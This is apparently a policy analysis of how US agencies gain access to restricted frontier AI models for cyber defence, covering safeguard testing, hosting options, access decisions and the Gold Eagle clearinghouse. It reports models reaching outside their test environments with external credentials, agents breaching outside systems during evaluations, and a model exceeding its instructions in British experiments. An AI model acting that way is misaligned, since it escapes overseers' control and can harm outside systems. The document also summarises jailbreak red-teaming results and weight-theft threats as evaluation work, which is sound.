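Passing tests against known attacks is weak evidence that safeguards will stop new ones, so testers also ask skilled people to break the safeguards and measure how long it takes. A failure that unlocks one task is much less serious than a universal jailbreak, which unlocks most or all harmful tasks at once. Anthropic aimed for its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and didn't expect them to be perfect.

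| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Six hours | A universal jailbreak | The Decoder |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks; no reliable completion of long tasks | Anthropic |
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two single-task failures, no universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
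| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No failures | Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days each | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak | Anthropic |

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), cites more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. The system card shows that roughly that many hours came from the public contest, whose entrants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, not Fable 5 itself. They made about 100,000 attempts, an average of 36 seconds each, and couldn't automate their attacks, as a serious criminal group would.

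Even 1,000 good hours without a universal jailbreak would leave some doubt. Suppose people of this skill take T hours on average to find one, and every hour has the same chance of success. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000/T), which is 5% when T is about 330. So the contest can't rule out a weakness that takes 330 hours to find on average, or roughly a week's work for eight people. That would meet Anthropic's aim of holding out for several days, but a determined team might still get through.

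AISI warned against concluding that Anthropic's filters are better because it spent six hours on GPT-5.5 and longer, with only partial success, on Fable 5. Its Fable 5 results were interim, came from a short testing window and required new methods, so the hours weren't comparable with those for other models. Anthropic's automated attacker allows a fairer comparison because it used the same short tasks each time. It completed 73% of them on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5. However, Anthropic built both the attacker and the filters, and may have missed the same things in each.

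Older evidence suggests that developers can make attacks much harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. But testers don't always get to check the final version of a model's safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, and that a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the last version.

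The third measure is how often safeguards block legitimate requests. On Anthropic's list of sensitive but harmless questions, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the time, against 0.35% for Opus 4.8. In actual use, the filters intervened in up to 5% of sessions, though some of those blocks were justified. Requests that go to Opus 4.8 instead still get an answer, so they presumably don't count as refusals. The list also wasn't concentrated on the subjects that the new filters cover. Neither the 0.01% nor the 5% figure is a good guide for a government security team, whose ordinary work looks like hacking.

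### The June failure, and how to rate one

Within days of the launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic replied that the result wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A report from Amazon led to the export order that took both models off the market. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

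Anthropic argued that the failure was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's public reports were on hold that month, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of this verdict on its own product.

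The two sides had no shared way to decide how serious a failure was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times worse than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0 regardless of its other scores, and reviewers may raise a rating but not lower it.

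Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before any tool could detect it, would have been severe. Today it would score 0 because every scanner finds it. Scoring this way is sensible for a single flaw, but it produces more lenient scores as public models improve. A skill that would have caused alarm in April may count as no gain by December, although far more people could then use it to attack. A government might reasonably want a second measure that doesn't change with what is publicly available.

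### Safeguards change faster than models

Anthropic kept loosening the filters after the summer. In August it cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, while still blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design. In September it released Fable 5.1, whose cyber filters intervened about 60% less often per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic attributed part of the drop to a policy change that let the model look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits. In November, Fable 5.2 reduced cyber blocks by about another 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

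Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, for which it found no critical jailbreak. But a filter may block fewer requests either because it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or because the developer has decided to allow more. Testers need to know which, and a result from June is weak evidence about a filter that Anthropic retrained in July. In June the company promised to share new safeguards with government testers after significant failures. CAISI and AISI already do similar work with OpenAI, including joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse.

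### Where the model runs

When an agency wants a model for its own work, much depends on whose computers run the model. The agency can send requests to the developer's service, use a copy that a cloud company runs in data centres reserved for government customers, or have a copy on a classified network with no internet connection.

| Where it runs | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can switch it off |
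|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | The developer | The agency and the developer | The developer |
| Government cloud | The cloud company | The agency, and others as the contract allows | The cloud company, and the developer if the contract allows |
| Classified network | The agency or a cleared contractor | The agency and cleared operators | Whoever runs the network |

Using the model through the developer's service protects the weights best, because they never leave the developer, but it gives the agency less privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, set in June, also covers traffic through other companies' clouds. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it on schedule in almost all cases. An agency looking for flaws would still be sending an outside company its source code and a growing list of unpatched flaws.

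The events of June also showed that an ordinary commercial cloud didn't protect customers from a shutdown by the developer. The export order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A government cloud would protect against this only if the contract said it did.

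In September Anthropic offered large customers a compromise on privacy called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in cloud infrastructure it controls and, by default, its own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, some in the public sector, and planned to phase it in from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The system would suit an agency better than the June rule, but the agency would be reviewing its own employees' conduct, so someone outside the team that uses the model should do the reviewing.

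A classified copy of a model keeps the prompts inside the government and can't be shut down remotely, but it is also harder to repair. Anthropic replaced its faulty filter in about two weeks on its own servers, whereas on an isolated network someone has to carry in each update and test it there. The developer can't watch for misuse either. Anthropic's system card rates monitoring as only a weak protection against the risk that a misaligned model might undermine decisions inside a major government, because the company sees much less of what happens at third parties. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations.

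Fable 5's filters run alongside the model and are not part of its weights. A thief who copied the weights of this public model would have something close to the restricted Mythos 5, restrained only by the refusals it learned in training. Copying the weights to more places is therefore riskier than the model's public status suggests, and an agency that hosts Fable 5 has to guard it as carefully as Mythos 5.

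### The unauthorised use of Mythos in April

The best-known failure to control access to a restricted model involved unauthorized use, not stolen weights. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member's job at a third-party contractor helped the group get in. They had been using the model since then, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

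Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own network, but unauthorised people had gained access to the model through the vendor's environment.

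Some controls became stricter afterwards, though it isn't clear that this case was the reason. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, and the 30-day retention rule followed a week later. Anthropic said it needed the rule to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and didn't mention the contractor in its announcement.

The incident would have been much worse if the vendor had held a copy of the weights. Anthropic could close an account on its own service, but it could not have recalled copied weights. Federal agencies depend heavily on contractors, so a model in government hands would have the same weakness, probably with more people involved.

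### What the order's requirements would take

Executive Order 14409 makes the government's 30-day access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The White House text does not define these requirements, and the framework that presumably defines them is unpublished.

Confidentiality covers the material that agencies and developers exchange during a review, such as prompts, scores and the developer's launch date. Agencies would need to list which offices may see each kind of material and set a date for deleting it.

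For cybersecurity, an agency would need encrypted storage, a test network separate from its ordinary systems, and a cap on how much data can leave. A model's weights take up so much space that the cap would make copying them out slow and easier to notice. In the summer of 2026 developers' AI agents breached outside systems during tests, so a test site also needs controls that quickly protect everyone else from the model. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself.

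The April case is most directly relevant to insider risk. An agency would have to vet contractors as well as employees, give each person their own account, log its use, and close it when they leave the project. Copying the weights should require two people's approval.

Intellectual property would include the weights, the model's design and anything testers learn about its training. Testers would also have to agree not to train another model on the model's outputs. That could affect who does the testing, since some government contractors build their own AI systems and would benefit from studying a competitor's.

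Limits on use may be the hardest to enforce. A model supplied for testing can also find flaws in a foreign network, and the NSA does both testing and foreign network operations. Enforcement would require a rule naming the permitted targets and someone outside the testing team to check the logs. Otherwise, an agency could go from evaluating a model to using it in operations for a month without anyone having decided to allow it.

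Nondisclosure agreements would mostly repeat existing law, because it is already a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets without authority. The exceptions in the agreements would matter more, because testers need to know whether they may warn a software maker about a flaw the model found, tell CISA that a safeguard has failed, or answer questions from Congress.

### What a "modified version" could mean

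In April the White House was considering giving agencies a "modified version" of Mythos. The phrase could describe several products, which differ in what the agency would lose.

One option is to keep the model and add filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An agency with that version would get roughly Opus 4.8's performance on cyber tasks, and how far that falls short of Mythos 5 depends on the task. In Anthropic's test of turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller for reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, at 83.8% against 78.1%. In finding new flaws in open-source software without hints, Mythos 5 produced at least a crash in 80.0% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%.

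An agency that only wants to find and patch its own flaws could therefore accept the filtered version and keep most of the benefit. An agency with thousands of flaws and too few people to fix them would miss the exploits more, since a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is urgent. Fable 5.1 narrowed the loss by allowing searches for vulnerabilities, but it still sent scans of compiled programs to an Opus model, which is a nuisance for agencies that run old commercial software without the source code.

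Developers can also lift filters for one subject and keep the rest. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to cyber defenders without the cyber filters and to approved biologists without the biology filters. This is probably the best modification for a department such as the Treasury, whose security team doesn't need virology. The team loses almost nothing it needs, and the remaining filters limit the damage if someone steals an account.

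OpenAI varies both filters and training by access level. Its Daybreak Blue level removes the outer cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model can still refuse some requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. OpenAI reserves its models specially trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Daybreak Red. Because training changes the weights, a thief who stole a hosted copy's weights would get its learned refusals but not its filters. The thief could then try to train the refusals away.

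A more cautious choice is to give agencies a security product that runs Mythos in the background. Anthropic's version, Claude Security, is available to customers on its enterprise plan even if they haven't joined the verification programme. With this kind of product, staff can't point the model at an unusual system or ask it to follow up a hunch.

Each special version also needs its own tests, and it may lag behind the main one. In 2026, that lag would have meant missing safety improvements. Anthropic put successive models in a deliberately weakened test environment, where most of the roughly 1,800 tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. An agency whose modified copy was still based on Mythos 5, the June model, in November would have been running the version most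 likely to reach outside its environment.

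## Deciding which agencies may use a restricted model

Before an agency can use a restricted model in its own work, the developer has to give it access and the White House has to agree, or at least not object. The agency also needs a lawful contract, a secure place to run the model, and instructions on what its staff may do with it. In the Mythos case, different people granted these permissions at different times. The NSA was using the model in April, while CISA, which defends civilian networks, waited until June.

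### From an email to a scan of federal code

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urged Wall Street leaders to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. The Treasury wanted the model for the same purpose and was still trying to get it a week later, according to The Straits Times.

On 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote to the technology and security chiefs of Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He told them that OMB was working with developers, other companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model". He did not promise access or give a date, but told them to expect more information within weeks.

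Three days later, an OMB spokesperson denied that the office was giving agencies access to anything or had any policy process on the subject, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*. Barbaccia had promised nothing, so the two statements don't strictly conflict on access. But it is hard to see how OMB could be preparing safeguards without a policy process. A department's security chief who read both statements would not have known whether to plan for the model.

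Talks were going on above OMB. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on the day of the denial. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites one administration official as saying that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's tools. Energy and the Treasury had a particular reason, because they help protect the electric grid and the financial system and could use Mythos to learn where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Unlike checking the Treasury's own software, this would require those companies and governments to agree to a search of their systems.

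A second administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government. That suspicion is reasonable when a company both warns of a danger and sells the remedy, but independent British tests supported much of the warning.

The NSA began using Mythos Preview before the talks finished, according to two sources who spoke to Axios within days of the meeting. One of them said other parts of the Department of War were using it too. Neither the NSA nor Anthropic had announced this, and the sources did not make clear what the NSA was using it for.

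CISA was not on Anthropic's access list, although the company had briefed it on Mythos's abilities. Axios could not establish why. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million, and its acting director had told lawmakers that it had fewer resources than he would like. Its weakened state may have made it slow to ask for access, or made others slow to include it. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos, but its access was for evaluation and did not let anyone use the model to defend a network.

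CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about nine weeks after the announcement. An official told DiMolfetta that the Office of the National Cyber Director still had not set clear limits on how CISA should use the model. Technology leaders elsewhere complained that the office had not properly briefed them on scanning for vulnerabilities. Export controls followed within days, but they applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, not to the older Mythos Preview.

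By early July CISA was using Mythos to search repositories of federal source code for vulnerabilities, according to three Reuters sources cited in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026). CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which also runs simulated attacks on agencies, was conducting the search. Two of the sources said it had found a large number of vulnerabilities, but they did not disclose how serious these were or which agencies' code the team had searched.

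Paganini also relayed Senator Mark Warner's 11 June account of a conversation with General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. In Warner's telling, the model had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". There is no public record of what access the model had at the start. Later that month, an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive systems during a testing exercise. This may be the same event, and the official's account is a safer basis for a decision than Warner's secondhand one. Either account would make an agency want to test its own systems.

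### Who can use Mythos in December

On 30 November Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for government customers and others with sensitive data. Anthropic limits the offer to verified teams, according to its launch page, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). An agency must pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and meet further eligibility conditions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). An agency can now apply much as a company does, whereas in April its access depended on negotiations between Anthropic and the White House.

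Press accounts of the launch mention one government contractor, Booz Allen, but no federal agency, so most public information about who has used Mythos comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

| Body | Reported access or interest | Reported in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview | April | Axios |
| CAISI | Testing Mythos Preview | April | Axios |
| Treasury | Negotiating access | April | Axios |
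| Energy | Wanted Anthropic's tools, according to an official | April | Axios |
| CISA | Full access to Mythos Preview | June | DiMolfetta |
| Parts of the NSA | Lost Mythos 5 | June | DiMolfetta |
| CISA | Scanning federal code with Mythos | July | Paganini |
| Verified public-sector security teams | May use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud | November | Anthropic |

An agency deciding in December can choose between Mythos and several strong alternatives, whereas in April the alternatives were much weaker. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) announced on 1 September that the public model was generally available in the government cloud. Verified teams can also use Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 there with adjusted cyber safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026).

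### What a search is worth

Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early programme, reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July, an average of more than 600 per reporting organisation. The organisations confirmed the flaws themselves, without an outside audit, and Anthropic did not publish how many were serious or had been repaired. The total therefore shows that the model finds many real flaws, but not how much safer anyone became.

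Booz Allen's case is closer to what an agency would do. One of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days. The company estimated that a larger team would once have needed months, but it sells security work to the government and so benefits from reporting a large saving. Even if the true saving were half as large, an agency with few security staff could examine code that it would otherwise never get to.

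How much Mythos would help an agency find software flaws depends on who else is searching the same software. Microsoft already uses AI to look for flaws in its own products, and it credited that work for the more than 1,400 fixes it released in October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). An agency that used Mythos to search Windows would mostly repeat Microsoft's work, and it couldn't repair Windows anyway. The case for access is strongest for software that the agency or its contractors wrote, such as a thirty-year-old system for paying benefits, because nobody else is likely to search it.

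There is also a strong case for letting an agency use the model itself to check the connections between its systems. Reviewers who check one service at a time can miss a flaw that appears only when two services exchange data, and several minor weaknesses can together expose sensitive records. CISA's reported searches covered code repositories, where reviewers can find many such weaknesses but usually can't see how an agency has configured its running network. A team inside the agency would be better placed to check that configuration.

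### How many flaws an agency can repair

Finding flaws faster helps only if someone repairs them before attackers find them too. Microsoft's September batch of nearly 1,000 fixes was already about ten times the usual monthly number, and administrators have to test and install them all on top of their other work. On 27 October, CISA gave federal agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that attackers were already using (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). An agency can drop everything for one emergency like that, but not for each of several hundred findings.

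Agencies may not have to fix every flaw. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerability work at CISA, told a government conference on 28 October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored," according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He advised agencies to begin with systems that face the internet and with flaws that attackers are known to have used. The figures for Microsoft support him. By late October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, and CISA had added 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those under active attack. Even if all 26 were among that year's fixes, they would be fewer than 1 in 150.

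The list records only attacks that somebody noticed, though, and a model can change how serious a flaw is. Gazlay's own team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw that could only crash a program into one that let an attacker run code remotely. A flaw that an agency sensibly ignored in January may therefore deserve attention in December. Gazlay asks for proof that a flaw is exploitable before telling anyone to act on it, and the restricted models are best at producing that proof. So a long repair queue does not by itself justify keeping Mythos out of an agency. A team could shorten the queue by using the model to test the flaws it already knows about, though using it only to find more would lengthen the queue.

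### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to deal with the repair problem across the whole economy. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, according to a clause reproduced by the law firm Paul Hastings. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Department of War.

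Outsiders report flaws through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts and ranks the reports. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports for decades, can then arrange for the maker of the flawed product to be told. Engineers from government and industry also work on the most urgent repairs, according to an official at a briefing described in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The government also does some of its own searching for flaws with closed models, including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

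A clearinghouse for vulnerability reports is a sound idea because it can merge duplicates, confirm each bug once and send a repair to everyone affected. Without one, if fifty organisations run the same model on the same open-source library, its volunteer maintainers may get fifty reports of one bug. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said a clearinghouse would be of real value if the organisers do it well.

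She doubted that they had the means. She said reports could wait weeks or months because the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the funding for enough analysts, and the White House has described Gold Eagle as using existing resources. Researchers around the world will also keep searching whatever software they like and reporting what they find to its maker. She thought the more realistic gain was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans, which would help every agency that gets Mythos.

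Other critics objected to the design. Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of vulnerabilities, and said the government should restaff it. He also thought the private sector was doing well without a government clearinghouse. Several companies have set up their own, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell and Chainguard's Athena. Security companies have an interest in that conclusion, but his point about CISA doesn't depend on it. The Treasury has experience with banks, which were among the first to use Mythos, but no comparable history with the people who maintain open-source software.

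Gold Eagle also collects unrepaired flaws, so a thief who broke into its database would get all of them at once. The usual reply, that attackers can increasingly find the flaws themselves, holds for easy flaws but less so for those that a restricted model found and a government engineer has confirmed.

Companies may hesitate to share flaws for legal reasons. Gold Eagle relies on the liability protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, according to another Cybersecurity Dive article. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that Congress had authorised these protections only until 30 September 2026. After that date, a company has to check whether they still apply before it shares a flaw.

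The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. More than three months later, Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the submissions as they arrive. MeriTalk's account of his speech does not give the number of flaws repaired. In August, Moussouris had urged the Treasury to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

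For an agency deciding whether to use Mythos, Gold Eagle is most useful for open-source and commercial software, where one repair serves thousands of users. It can also tell the agency which patches to install first, but it can't install them or repair software that only the agency runs, such as a benefits system.

### People, data and suppliers

An analyst with access to Mythos has an unusually strong hacking tool and a list of systems to use it on. In Booz Allen's case, one person learned where eight working systems were weak. Having one person do this work saves money, but it makes a dishonest or careless insider more dangerous. In April, a contractor's access helped outsiders reach the model. Named accounts and outside review of the logs reduce this risk, as they do during testing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to name the people responsible for their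 AI agents, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

The model can also exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm, as Mythos 5 did in 9 of 43 British cyber experiments, according to 凤凰网. Newer versions did better in Anthropic's own tests. Still, an agency should start by having the agent search a copy of its payments system, because an agent searching the live system could do more harm. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for. Many searches need far fewer permissions than that employee has.

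Agencies were right to worry about their data in April, when Anthropic offered Mythos through its own service and commercial clouds. The government cloud removes part of that worry, because US citizens run its day-to-day operations and approved customers may use Mythos there with data that falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for defence technology. Those rules mainly cover who may see technical information. They don't settle how long the developer keeps an agency's prompts or who may read the findings, so the agency has to get those terms in writing. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure said that an attacker who alters the logs behind an AI system also deprives the agency of its audit trail, so it needs locked copies of the logs.

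The June export controls and the White House limits on the NSA's access showed the danger of depending on one supplier. The government caused both interruptions, so a contract with a reliable company would not have prevented them. An agency therefore needs a second model ready, however much it trusts its first supplier.

OpenAI is the obvious candidate for a second developer. In December it made its restricted GPT-6 Cyber available to eligible customers on Amazon's cloud and announced that a newer version would follow. It did not mention Amazon's government region, so an agency would have to ask whether the model is available there. Using both developers through Amazon would also leave the agency dependent on a single cloud company.

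Anthropic's legal standing had little effect on which agencies got Mythos. The president had told all agencies to drop the company's products within six months, but a court blocked that ban in March. In April the supply-chain-risk designation barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts, though the company could do business with the rest of the government while the court case continued. CISA was therefore free to use Mythos, while the NSA, which belongs to the Department of War, had the harder legal case. Yet the NSA had the model about two months before CISA did. The law does not explain this difference, which may be due to the NSA's technical staff, its classified mission or its closer relations with Anthropic. For an ordinary civilian agency, the legal risk is mainly that Anthropic's status will change in the middle of a project.

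### One central service or many users

Kelley reported on 11 June 2026 that officials had considered having CISA use the model to search other agencies' networks (*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). CISA reportedly searched federal code a few weeks later, which was a step in that direction.

A central service would give a small agency with two security specialists the same search for security flaws as a large department, which matters because attackers often target the weakest network they can find. Fewer people would have accounts, and one team would get good at telling real flaws from false alarms and would notice when the same mistake appeared in several departments.

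But CISA has lost much of its staff, and a team unfamiliar with a system needs help from the people who run it. People who know the system still have to confirm the findings and approve each repair, as unwire.hk stressed in its account of the GovCloud launch. A central service would therefore spare agencies the search for weaknesses but not most of the work that follows. It would also hold a list of weaknesses across the whole government, which raises the same problem as Gold Eagle's database.

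It would probably be better for CISA to run searches on behalf of agencies that can't do them well themselves, and for a few large departments with experienced teams to have their own access. CISA would record who is searching what to avoid duplicate work. This unequal access would make protection more equal only if CISA actually runs searches for the agencies without accounts. A published waiting time would let those agencies hold CISA to that.

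Under the April arrangement, the NSA had Mythos but CISA, which electricity companies and hospitals look to for advice, did not, and there was no reason for the difference. CISA could read a briefing on the model but couldn't advise those organizations from experience on using it to defend a network.

### What waiting costs

The considerations above favor choosing agencies carefully, but that takes time. Anthropic estimated that rivals would catch up within six to twelve months, so an agency that began in December may have used up most of its head start. The White House has treated that head start as important. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior official told Politico the government wanted to secure American systems before partners such as Britain received the newest models. That reasoning makes sense only if agencies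 are using the time to find vulnerabilities and repair them.

Cybernews' *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* reported that in November intruders got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes unit, an open-source analysis system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*, citing the New York Times, reported that investigators believed the attackers of the intelligence system may have used ARTEX, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had reportedly released earlier in the year.

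The public accounts don't show whether Mythos would have prevented these breaches, because they don't explain how the intruders got in. Gazlay had said a month earlier that attackers were still getting into critical infrastructure by familiar methods. A stolen password can let an attacker into a fully patched system, so an agency without good control of its accounts should fix that first, whatever it decides about AI. The ARTEX report weakens one argument for waiting, that keeping strong models out of agencies keeps these abilities rare, because attackers who can download an adequate model don't need an agency's copy of Mythos.

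An agency loses fairly little by putting off Mythos for three months if it runs a public model in the government cloud and repairs its internet-facing systems in the meantime, but it loses a great deal if it does nothing until the White House sends clear instructions. In June, several agencies appeared to be doing roughly the latter.

### A civilian agency decides

A hypothetical agency pays benefits to several million people. It has 300 code repositories, 40 of them for systems on the public internet, and its staff can repair and test about 25 flaws a week. A sensible review would start with the questions that are easy to answer and could settle whether the agency may use the model.

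1. May the agency use this supplier, and what would it do if that changed? A dated opinion from its lawyers should cover the court cases, any presidential order in force and any export control on the model. A practice run with another developer's model would show whether work could continue. Suppose the lawyers say yes and the practice run succeeds.

2. What could an attacker reach? The evidence is an up-to-date inventory of systems, with lists from vendors of the components in their products. The agency finds that its lists are good for its own code and poor for bought software. It decides to search the 40 internet-facing repositories first and to ask vendors for the missing lists.

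3. Would a public model do the job? The agency runs Fable on ten of the repositories and asks CISA to search the same ten with Mythos. Engineers then count the serious flaws that they can confirm from each. If Mythos adds few, the agency can stop here and keep the public model. Suppose it adds several, all in the connections between the payment system and the public website.

4. Can the staff repair what a search finds? Last quarter's repair records give the answer. If a full search confirmed 1,200 flaws, repairing them all at 25 a week would take 48 weeks. If 60 of them proved exploitable from the internet, repairing those would take less than three. The agency therefore agrees beforehand that it will repair the proven and exposed flaws first, and that it will not search the other 260 repositories until it has done so.

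5. Should CISA do the searching? CISA would need to give a date in writing, and the agency would need to name people who know the old payment system well enough to check the findings. At Booz Allen's pace one analyst could search 40 repositories in about four days. If CISA can deliver within a month, the agency doesn't need accounts of its own. Suppose the wait is six months, so the agency applies for access.

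6. Who would see the code and the findings? The contract should state how long the developer and the cloud company keep each. The security chief should also remove a test user and check that the account stops working at once. The agency gives access to three employees, and to no contractors for now, and it has them search a copy of the payment system that contains no real claimants' records.

7. When would the agency give up the model? Before starting, it counts the exploitable flaws still open on its internet-facing systems, and it counts them again after three months. The first search may push the number up. If it is still no lower at the end, the agency should let the access lapse and spend the money on people who can repair software.

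## Security authorization and purchase

An agency that has decided to use a model still needs a signed security authorization for the system the model runs on, and a contract or other lawful basis for having the model. It needs both even if the model did well in CAISI's tests.

### Who approves the security

A model that agency staff reach over the internet is a cloud service, so it normally goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Reviewers examine the service around the model, including how the company encrypts data, controls its own employees' accounts, patches its servers and reports security breaches. They don't assess whether the model gives good answers or might break out of a test environment. FedRAMP grades services as Low, Moderate or High, according to how much damage a breach would do.

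In the traditional authorization process, a company documents hundreds of security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency sponsors the application. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* called the process "often lengthy" in August 2025. Developers worked around it by selling their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited.

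GSA announced a faster route to authorization, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Companies submit evidence for a list of Key Security Indicators, and software can check much of it automatically and keep checking it after approval. According to FedRAMP's timeline, the programme completed 144 authorizations in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared its backlog. FedRAMP initially approved 12 of 26 submissions in the first 20x pilot, at the Low level. By March 2026 it had approved 8 of 14 in the second, at the Moderate level, and it expected to approve more from both.

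FedRAMP also prioritized some AI products for authorization, starting with ChatGPT Enterprise. According to FedRAMP's entry for the product, the government's council of chief information officers had recommended it and more than five of the largest agencies wanted it. A newcomer would struggle to show that much demand, so prioritization mostly helps companies that agencies already know.

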